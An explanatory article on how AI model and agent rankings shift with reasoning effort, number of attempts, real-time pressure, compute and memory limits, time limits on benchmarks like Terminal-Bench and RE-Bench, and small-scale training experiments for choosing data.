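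A large difference in quality can outweigh a large difference in thinking time. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models two designs for a machine-learning experiment, one from a published paper and the other a copy with a deliberate flaw. A model got credit only if it picked the sound design in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 of these pairs, they varied the effort setting, which controls roughly how long a model reasons. Every model did better with more reasoning, although the gains shrank at the highest settings. Yet Anthropic's Opus 5 at its lowest effort matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

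This is good evidence that a short limit needn't change a ranking when one model is much stronger, but weaker evidence about closely matched models. An important difference from the GSM8K test is that a model with an effort setting stops on its own, while a token budget can cut it off in the middle of a calculation. Most of the paper's authors have ties to Anthropic, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the test.

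Effort settings with the same name are a poor basis for comparing models. At "low" effort, Gemini and GPT models wrote about ten times as many tokens as Opus 4.7, so a leaderboard that ran every model at "low" would give some far more reasoning than others. Ebadian and colleagues avoided this by plotting accuracy against the number of tokens each model used.

### One attempt or many

Letting a model try again is another way to give it more time. This helps when something can check the answers, as unit tests do for computer code. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

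pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ

where the average is over all the problems.

The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts per problem grows. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After further training, it has an 80% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt, the trained model solves 40% of the problems and the base model 10%. The base model takes the lead at the seventh attempt, and with 50 attempts it solves over 99% of the problems, while the trained model solves 50%.

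Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems, software checks its final answers, and training makes the successful outputs more likely. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in a set called Minerva, a base model of 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version. The same pattern appeared in programming and in questions about images.

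With enough attempts, a base model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model improved the results at every number of attempts.

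Other researchers dispute that conclusion. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on problems at the edge of what the model can solve. But *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary training of this kind can only use, preserve or lose correct solutions that the base model already had.

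*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examined problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but as training went on, the model increasingly lost other problems that it could solve before. The gains may be partly luck, because a problem that the base model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256. The base model would probably solve some of these problems with another 256 attempts. This objection doesn't apply to a second experiment in the paper, in which training only on problems where all eight practice attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

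Both sides had mostly assumed that the curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested this by requiring statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some small number of attempts and behind at some larger one. Of nine publicly available trained models, tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models, but Yang tested them with a shorter token limit and partly different problems.

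The token limit alone could determine whether two models' curves crossed. Yang compared DeepScaleR, a trained model with 1.5 billion weights, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. With 8,000 tokens per answer, the curves didn't cross within 64 attempts. With 16,000 they seemed to cross, but the evidence was too weak to be sure, and with 32,000 they clearly did. The base model writes longer answers, so the shorter limits held it back more. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 31% of its answers and 12% of DeepScaleR's.

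Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems, with 32,000 tokens per answer. The table gives each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The first two are true reversals, with the base model overtaking DeepScaleR somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts and ProRL somewhere between 12 and 63. Liu and colleagues trained ProRL for longer, so longer training did not prevent the reversal here. Neither of the larger models fell measurably behind its base model.

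A crossing that fails Yang's test may still be real, because the losses are small and hard to detect. An earlier test of ProRL with 1,000 problems had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the loss. When Yang trained four versions of another small model and gave each 4,096 attempts at 3,000 problems, all four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

Yang also traced the losses to a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The trained models lost the ability to solve 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, usually because they kept giving the same wrong answer. On average, training improved results on the hard problems.

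The reversal is real for some models, but it is smaller and less common than it appeared in the early plots. The trained model is the better choice for a single attempt, though the base model is also worth testing when there is time for hundreds of attempts and a reliable way to check them.

### Games that do not wait

In most tests of AI agents, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that continue while the agent thinks. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it cooks with a scripted partner.

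The games run on a clock that counts tokens. At a setting of 8,000 tokens per step, the game moves forward each time the agent has generated 8,000 tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action. If it hasn't, the player keeps moving in the same direction, or stands still in Overcooked. Because the clock counts tokens, hardware speed doesn't affect the results. Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token on DeepSeek's own service, where 8,000 tokens would take roughly six minutes.

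The experiment compared a reactive agent with a planning agent. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses one action at every step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and then produces a plan of several moves. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each is an average of 32 runs at medium difficulty.

| Agent and tokens per step | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked | Average |
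|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Planning, 16,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Planning, 8,000 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Planning, 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reactive, all settings | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The reactive agent's score is constant because the experimenters limited it to 4,000 tokens per action, so it was never late. The planning agent does far better with 32,000 tokens per step and far worse with 4,000. If its plan takes 16,000 tokens, the plan is ready before the game moves at the slowest setting. At the fastest setting, the game has moved four steps by then, and the plan describes a position that no longer exists. In one run, the snake hit a wall because it was following a plan made for an earlier position.

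The crossover point differs between games. At 16,000 tokens per step, the planning agent already seems to be behind in Snake but is still far ahead in Overcooked. Small gaps in the table are unreliable. The planning agent scored 0.16 higher in Overcooked when it had less time, probably by chance, so its 0.06 deficit in Freeway at 8,000 tokens isn't good evidence of a reversal there. The averages at the two extremes differ by much more.

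V3 and R1 are different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on hard levels with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, which can run with reasoning on or off. Its average score over the three games was 0.42 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it was 0.81 at 32,000 tokens per step, 0.44 at 16,000 and 0.06 at 8,000. The ranking again reverses, with the two settings about equal at 16,000 tokens.

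Harder levels hurt the reactive agent as well. With 8,000 tokens per step, the V3-based agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones. It often took the nearest food and trapped itself a few moves later. The planning agent still scored lower at that speed, with its average falling from 0.31 to 0.04. Reasoning was more valuable on the hard levels, but the planning agent didn't have time to finish it.

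Cutting the reasoning short did not solve the problem. When the experimenters ran R1 as a reactive agent and forced it to stop after 4,000 tokens, its average score was 0.01. The agent usually produced a useful action only when its reasoning ended within the limit.

A design called AgileThinker, which runs both models at once, worked much better. R1 keeps planning, and near the end of each step V3 reads R1's unfinished reasoning and the current game state, then picks an action. As the time per step shrank from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens, AgileThinker's average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. The planning agent was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens, with 0.92, but AgileThinker led on average at the other three settings. Part of its advantage comes from the extra computing power used to run two models.

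The token clock works well for comparing agents that use the same model. It works less well for comparing different models, because a small model usually generates tokens faster than a large one and the clock doesn't measure that advantage. Wen and colleagues warn against using their scores to compare models. An evaluator who wants to compare models needs a clock that counts seconds, like the time limits that some benchmarks set for coding agents.

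### The best model size depends on the task

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured delay in real time. They tested four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on two tasks. One is a simulated stock exchange, where the agents that respond fastest get the best prices. The other is Street Fighter, a fighting game, where they rated the models by wins and losses. The table shows the models with their weights stored as 8-bit numbers. The paper lists only the best six set-ups for each task.

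| Weights | Delay | Daily return from trading | Street Fighter rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 801 ms | +23.1% | not in the top six |
| 7 billion | 394 ms | −12.9% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 222 ms | not in the top six | 2.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 142 ms | not in the top six | −1.3 |

The largest model was best at trading even though it was the slowest. The smaller ones often missed profitable patterns, and a bad trade loses money even when it is made quickly. In Street Fighter, the model with 3 billion parameters was best. The smallest model was faster but chose worse moves. Its extra speed didn't help because the game accepts only about five actions a second, so reducing the delay below 200 milliseconds brings no benefit.

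The Street Fighter results also suggest that the smaller model won through speed alone, because the larger model did better when their delays were nearly equal. Storing weights in fewer bits makes a model faster but less accurate. With 16-bit weights, the 3-billion-parameter model took 349 milliseconds and had a rating of 0.3. With a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights, the 7-billion-parameter model took 354 milliseconds and had a rating of 2.3.

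Kang and colleagues used such mixtures to find the best balance between speed and accuracy for each task. For trading, storing a fifth of the 14-billion-parameter model's layers in 4 bits cut the delay to 713 milliseconds and raised the return to 26.5%. Storing two-fifths that way cut the delay to 623 milliseconds, but the return fell to 12.9%. In Street Fighter, a similar change raised the 3-billion-parameter model's rating from 2.2 to 6.0.

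The ranking reversed between the two tasks, but the experimenters didn't vary the time limit within either one. The trading result is also fragile because it comes from two stocks on a single day, the paper gives no error margins, and the largest model ran on several processors while the others ran on one. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a time-sensitive task needs a small model.

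### Training under time pressure

The agents in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym used models that had learned to reason without time limits. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with 4 billion weights in games that keep moving while it reasons. The model sees each new position while it is still reasoning, and the game speeds up gradually during training.

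They compared it with two other ways of training the same model. One used games that wait for the player. The other used games that keep moving, but forced the model to act before each step ended, even if it hadn't finished reasoning. The table shows how often each version won a form of the road-crossing game Frogger that it hadn't practised.

| Tokens per step | Trained in waiting games | Forced to act every step | New method |
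|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The forced version leads by 2.6 points at 400 tokens per step and trails by 45 points at 50, but it is safer to treat the first result as a tie than to call this a reversal. The 2.6-point lead is doubtful because each figure comes from eight attempts at each of 256 starting positions. Attempts from the same position tend to have similar results, so the 2,048 games provide less evidence than the same number of independent games would. Schneider and colleagues also describe the two methods as on a par at 400 tokens per step.

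The two older methods failed for different reasons. At 50 tokens per step, the version trained in waiting games lost every game because a car hit it before it acted. The forced version always acted in time but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. With the new method, the model lost 19% of its games by acting too late and 12% through bad moves. It had learned to reason for longer only when waiting was safe.

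In Snake, the experimenters added the three parts of the method one at a time. These are average scores on tasks like those used in training:

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting games | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Moving games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| With new positions during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| With a gradual increase in speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

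Switching to moving games raised the score by 0.40 to 0.53 at every speed. Seeing new positions then helped mainly at the slowest speed, 200 tokens per step. The gradual increase in speed helped only at the two faster speeds, so an experiment run only at the slowest would have shown no benefit from it.

The complete method removes much of the trade-off between reasoning and speed, at least in these games. Averaged over the tasks used in training, the model's score fell by 18% between the slowest and fastest settings, while the forced version's fell by 43%. At every speed, the reasoning model also did at least as well as a version trained to act without reasoning, so the ranking didn't reverse, unlike in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym.

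It is too early to say how far this result extends, because the experiments used one small model in two simple games and measured time in tokens. The method also needs a game whose speed the trainer can control, so it can't be used for practice in the physical world. Each training run ended at a chosen speed, so the results seem to come from a separate model for each setting. For an agent that will be used in both slow and fast conditions, a single trained model would need to be tested in all of them.

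## Does the leaderboard change when agents have less time, memory or processing power?

It can, although most experiments so far have widened or narrowed the gaps between agents without changing their order. In one test, extra memory and processing power raised a single model's score by more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard. In another, extra time removed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses. The clearest reversal is from 2024, when AI agents beat human experts at research tasks with a two-hour limit but lost to them with a 32-hour limit.

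### Why the machine is part of the test

A coding agent's result can depend on the computer it uses, whereas an evaluator can mark a model's answers to exam questions on any computer. The agent installs software, compiles programs, runs tests and reads the results before it decides what to do next. If the machine runs out of memory or the time limit passes, the agent can fail even though its plan would have worked.

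Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment, and has its own limits on processors, memory and time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the task writers based these limits on the resources they had used themselves. Some limits were so tight that the reference solution or the marking program ran into them.

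A memory limit involves two numbers, the amount the operator reserves for the container and the amount the container can use before the system kills it. Suppose the recommended memory for a task is 4 gigabytes. If an operator sets both numbers to 4, a program that briefly needs 4.1 is killed. If another operator reserves 4 and sets the ceiling at 12, the same program keeps running. Both operators have followed the recommendation, but they have tested their agents under different conditions.

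Problems with the machines running a test can also remove tasks from it. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The missing 23 problems make up 4.6% of the benchmark, which is enough to affect the ranking of models with close scores.

### Six resource settings for one model

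Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and infrastructure errors affected as many as 6% of tasks. Anthropic's cluster killed any container that exceeded its recommended resources, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed them temporarily. Segato (2026) therefore ran the benchmark at six resource settings with the same model, harness and tasks (*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*).

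| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. That hardly changed the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by nearly 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain, so the agent must also have solved tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as loading large software packages or running memory-intensive tests.

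The 6-point difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01) and larger than many gaps at the top of leaderboards. A leaderboard can therefore put the wrong model first if the competing companies ran their models on differently configured machines, although the experiment held the model fixed and so did not show a rank reversal. Chance can produce differences of a similar size when each agent runs only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

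One task suggests how less memory could reverse a ranking. The agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before they reach the problem. Writing the mathematics from scratch takes far less memory. A model that tends to install large packages could therefore fall behind models that it beats when memory is plentiful.

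The leaderboard might change, but this hasn't been shown. Segato repeated the main tests on other Anthropic models, and extra resources helped them too, but by different amounts. Two models 3 points apart would change places only if extra resources raised the lower one's score by over 3 points more than the other's, and the article reports no such case. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

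### Thirty-two times as long

Time limits matter more than memory on Terminal-Bench. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of the failed attempts on version 2.1, a repaired edition of the benchmark, ran out of time under the standard limits. The share was 68% for agents using Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 18% for those using Google's Gemini CLI. The two harnesses ran different models, so these figures aren't a fair comparison between them. The analysis also excludes the roughly 27% of attempts that infrastructure problems spoiled.

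Extra time could help some agents much more than others. Suppose two agents each fail 40% of their attempts, and timeouts account for 68% of the first agent's failures but only 18% of the second's. More time could raise the first agent's score by up to 27 percentage points and the second's by up to 7.

Buchanan and colleagues then extended the limits to up to 32 times the original. They compared OpenAI's harness, Codex, with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness, running the same OpenAI models in both. Under the standard limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, but most of that gap disappeared under the longest limits. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

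Codex therefore seems to improve these models' speed more than their capability. Its lead shrinks with more time but doesn't reverse, so it is still the better choice for someone with a tight deadline, though there is much less reason to choose it if they can wait. Buchanan and colleagues tested only some of their agents at the longer limits because of the cost, so the study doesn't give a full leaderboard at each time limit.

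A harness that runs out of time can also lower a model's place among its rivals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists these scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | With Terminus-2 | With Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.2% |

GPT-5.3-Codex comes third if every model uses Terminus-2 and first if OpenAI's models use Codex. If speed explains much of its 12.6-point gain with Codex, a longer time limit might put it first even with Terminus-2. But Gemini and Claude would also benefit from extra time, so an evaluator would have to run all three models with the longer limit to find out.

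In Buchanan and colleagues' results, two models may change places as the budget grows. They plotted the share of tasks that each agent solved in at least one attempt against its budget. GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved many tasks early, while GPT 5.4 needed more time and tokens. On version 2.0, GPT 5.4 seems to have overtaken GLM 5.1 by the largest budget. On version 2.1, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks and finished ahead, so it led at both the smallest and largest budgets. The comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves, since GLM 5.1 ran in Claude Code and GPT 5.4 in Terminus-2. The smaller models they tested, such as Qwen 3.5 9B, levelled off well below the leaders even with extra time.

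### What the repairs changed

GLM 5.1 gained those eight tasks because the benchmark had changed. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, and the maintainers released the repaired set as version 2.1. The most common fault, present in 16 tasks, was a mismatch between the instructions and the marking. In one task, the marking program required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, but the instructions didn't mention this.

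Nineteen agents ran on the original and repaired versions of the benchmark under the standard protocol. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. No agent moved more than three places, which was how far Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

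Some repairs raised resource limits, usually to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and marking program needed. In a few tasks, the maintainers changed only the marking or only the limits, so the two kinds of repair can be compared. The scores are averages over all the agents.

| Task | What changed | Solved in version 2.0 | Solved in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | marking | 5.0% | 80.0% |
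| polyglot-rust-c | marking | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| crack-7z-hash | time and memory | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| gpt2-codegolf | memory | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| torch-pipeline-parallelism | memory | 8.3% | 10.0% |

Correcting the marking helped far more on these tasks than changing the limits did. But the new limits were only meant to make each task feasible, so their small gains don't contradict the large effect of a 32-fold extension.

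A repair can also favour one harness. Z.ai had earlier published its own corrected edition, with containers adapted to Claude Code. Among other things, it installed a program whose absence had crashed that harness. Z.ai reported that changes of this kind alone raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%. Version 2.1 contains no repairs for a particular harness, so every agent faces the same tasks.

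### An eight-hour limit

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, gives every task a limit of eight hours, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. The maintainers followed Segato's method of running the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then picking a setting that doesn't affect the final scores.

Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and it sometimes hit its limit on output length. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped. Its score may therefore depend on such limits even in a test designed to make them irrelevant.

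The maintainers also removed eight tasks from version 3.0 and fixed 19, so a model may change places between the two versions because of the new limit or any of these task changes. They now treat a change in resources as a new major version, which means running every agent again before comparing scores.

Under an eight-hour limit, an agent that solves a task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that needs seven hours. That limit is sensible for measuring what an agent can do when nobody is waiting. But a developer who wants a bug fixed before a meeting needs the ranking under a ten-minute limit, which could have a different leader.

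Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, removed time pressure even more deliberately. They tested 15 downloadable models on 24 tasks, such as booking a rail trip or checking invoices. They based the time limits on the slowest model so that every model could use its full token budget. None of the 1,080 attempts reached a time limit, although 23 ended because the agent ran out of tokens.

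The slowest model, Gemma 4 31B, tied for first place by completing 22 of the 24 tasks in their basic form. In a trial run it produced 6.9 tokens a second. At that rate, using its full allowance of 98,304 tokens would take about four hours. It might have lost first place under a time limit chosen to suit a faster model, but the experiment can't show whether it would have. The models also didn't all run on the same hardware, so results under a strict time limit would have depended partly on the speed of the machines.

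### Scoring agents against strict limits

Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *AgentSLABench*, take the opposite approach and make resource limits part of every task. Choosing a substitute for a product that is out of stock, for example, comes with four processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and 180 seconds. The container stops any agent that exceeds its time or memory, and the attempt counts as a failure. A successful attempt then gets this score:

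score = min(1, time limit / time used) × min(1, cost limit / cost) × min(1, memory limit / memory used)

A failed attempt scores zero, and adjusting the scores of successful attempts could in principle change a ranking. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time but spends twice its cost limit, while agent B succeeds 60% of the time and stays within every limit. A's adjusted score is 45% and B's is 60%, so A ranks higher on success and B ranks higher on adjusted success, with no change in operating conditions. If the container enforces the time and memory limits, only the cost term can have this effect, because an agent that exceeds either of those limits fails.

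The adjustment changed nothing in the experiment. The best agent for each of the five main tasks stayed within all its limits, so its adjusted score equalled its success rate. The limits were too loose to constrain the agents. The shopping-substitution agent, for example, typically took 142 milliseconds of the 180 seconds it was allowed. With three runs per agent and task, the 95% confidence intervals stretched from 0% to 100% on three of the five tasks, so the results couldn't have shown which of two closely matched agents was better.

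### AI agents against human experts

The best-known ranking reversal due to working time comes from RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR released in 2024. It has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

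An evaluator who tested only the two-hour limit would have concluded that AI agents were far better than human engineers at this work. That result would have justified using an agent for work due the same afternoon, but not replacing a laboratory's engineers on a week-long project.

Models have improved since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* reports that the share of attempts marked successful in METR's logs was 7% for OpenAI's o1, 19% for o3, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind reported average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where a human reference solution scores 1. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94.

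The crossover point is probably well beyond where it was in 2024, if it still exists. We can't locate it from these later figures, because they don't compare people and AI agents at several time limits. An average of 1.27 could be higher than what an expert achieves in eight hours but lower than what the same expert would achieve in 32.

### Agents that share a machine

Agents in a commercial service often compete for the same processors, disks and memory. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how this slows them down. The language model ran on a remote service, while the agents' tools (the programs they use to search and to write code) ran on one machine with 24 virtual processors and 216 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how much the average time per request grew when 6 requests arrived per second instead of 0.5.

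| Benchmark | Work the agent does | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | searches a local copy of Wikipedia passages | 13.1 times |
| TriviaQA | searches the same kind of local collection | 10.2 times |
| BigCodeBench | writes Python functions | 6.4 times |
| SWE-bench | repairs software | 2.4 times |
| BFCLv4 | searches the web | 1.5 times |
| QASC | searches the web | 1.04 times |
| APPS | solves programming puzzles | no noticeable change |

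Agents that search a local collection slow down most because their searches all need the machine's processors. Local work took up 62% of their time even when requests ran one at a time. Web-searching agents spend most of their time waiting for other companies' servers, and many agents can wait at once without slowing each other down. The disk was the main problem for BigCodeBench. It was already writing about 200 megabytes a second at the lightest load, and its maximum was 207.

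These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking on speed. Suppose one agent answers questions from a local collection in 10 seconds and another answers them by searching the web in 50 seconds. If they slowed down as much as the HotpotQA and BFCLv4 agents did, respectively, they would take 131 and 75 seconds at the higher load. This is only an illustration, since Choi and colleagues did not run both kinds of agent on the same questions.

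The number of processor cores also changed how much a fast model helped. Choi and colleagues made the language model take three times as long to respond, with software-repair requests arriving at 0.5 a second. This made the average repair take 2.59 times as long with eight cores for the tools, but only 1.50 times as long with two. The increase was smaller with two cores because the agents were already queueing to run their tests, and slower responses spread those tests out. An operator with a small machine therefore loses less speed by choosing a slower, more accurate model than an operator with a larger one.

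There was also no single best way to share the processors. Choi and colleagues tried a rule that limits the number of tools running at once to the number of cores and makes the rest wait. At the same request rate, it made HotpotQA requests 3.23 times as fast on average but made SWE-bench requests take 2.76 times as long. HotpotQA's local searches benefited because they no longer competed for processors. For SWE-bench's software repair tasks, the extra waiting outweighed that benefit.

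The experiment replayed the recorded decisions of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, at every load to keep the comparison fair. It therefore measures delay and can't show whether agents solve fewer tasks on a busy machine or whether two models swap ranks. With a fixed time limit, a 2.4-fold slowdown would probably push some software repairs past the deadline. Agents that run many tests on the machine would then lose more points than agents that mostly wait for the model, even if the extra testing makes them more accurate on a lightly loaded machine.

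## Do rankings from small tests hold at larger scale?

Rankings from small tests usually hold at larger scale, unless the results are close. Small training runs pick the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, and most AI models keep their order when evaluators lengthen the input from 128,000 tokens to a million. A slight change in one training setting can also reverse a ranking, even at the same scale.

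Neither training scale nor input length involves a queue. Rankings change because of how models learn and how they cope with long text.

### How two loss curves cross

Training a large language model costs too much to repeat for every idea. Developers therefore compare datasets and designs on small models and assume that the winner will also win at full size. They usually compare loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss tends to fall smoothly as compute (the number of calculations used in training) grows, and developers often describe it with a formula called a scaling law:

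loss = E + A × x^(−α)

Here x is the compute, E is a floor that the loss can't go below, A is how far the loss is above that floor at x = 1, and α determines how fast the loss falls as x grows. Suppose design P has a loss of 2 + 4x^(−0.2) and design Q has a loss of 2 + 6x^(−0.3).

| Compute, x | Loss of P | Loss of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 4.52 | 5.01 |
| 58 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.76 |
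| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 2.10 |

P starts lower but Q improves faster, so the curves cross where x^0.1 = 6/4, which gives x = 1.5^10, or about 58. A developer who stopped testing at x = 10 would see P well ahead and choose the wrong design for any model past that point.

### Choosing training data with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small experiments identify the better training data. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, and compared the datasets in all 300 possible pairs. The better dataset in a pair was the one whose 1-billion-parameter models scored higher on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over three runs. The ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A 150-million-parameter run needs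 about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, because the model and its training data are both about 15% as large.

That leaves about 60 pairs wrong, but not all of them are reversals. For some datasets, repeated runs at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks, so which of two similar datasets scores higher is partly luck. Magnusson and colleagues saw the curves cross frequently but found it hard to separate true crossings from noise.

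None of the eight curve-fitting methods tested led to better decisions than a single-size ranking that used the same compute, even though curves fitted through several sizes could predict a change in ranking at larger sizes and a single-size ranking can't.

A benchmark can also be too hard for small models. On two coding benchmarks, the small models' accuracy predicted the better dataset little more often than chance. When the experimenters instead measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, their predictions were right about 80% of the time. This change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

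### Tuning each contender separately

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size, but one dataset may do best with settings that suit another badly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* by training a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a collection of web text, and on a version of DCLM with more of the repeated text removed. The original gave better results at one learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters), but the other version did better at a slightly higher rate.

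They explain this with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss by roughly

−gη + ½hη²

where g measures how well the dataset pushes the model in a useful direction and h measures the effect of curvature. When η is tiny, the first term decides which dataset is better. As η grows, the second term can outweigh it and reverse the order.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They ranked 23 datasets using small models and compared the ranking with that from larger models, which they tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. If scores follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 mean that roughly 78% and 88% of dataset pairs are in the right order.

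The one-step formula explains why rankings reverse, but not why the order at a tiny learning rate should match the order after tuning. Wang and colleagues support that match with their experiments and with a proof for a much simpler kind of network. Their largest models had 1 billion parameters, so the method still needs testing at the sizes companies train.

Developers can also get good results at ordinary settings. *Olmix* (2026) used 30-million-parameter models to choose the proportion of each source in a training mixture. These models' ranking of mixtures had a correlation of 0.896 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models. By the same conversion, the two rankings agreed on roughly 86% of pairs.

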